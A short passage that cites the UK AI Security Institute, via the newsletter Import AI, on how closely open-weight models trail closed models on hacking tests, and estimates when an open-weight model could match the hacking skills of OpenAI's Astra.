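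According to the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), recent open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier on hacking tests. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. If the 4-to-7-month gap applied to Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open-weight model could match its hacking skills between January and April 2027. It could well take longer, since the institute found a somewhat wider gap on long simulated attacks. But these gaps are for models as their developers release them, and further RL by outsiders could narrow them.
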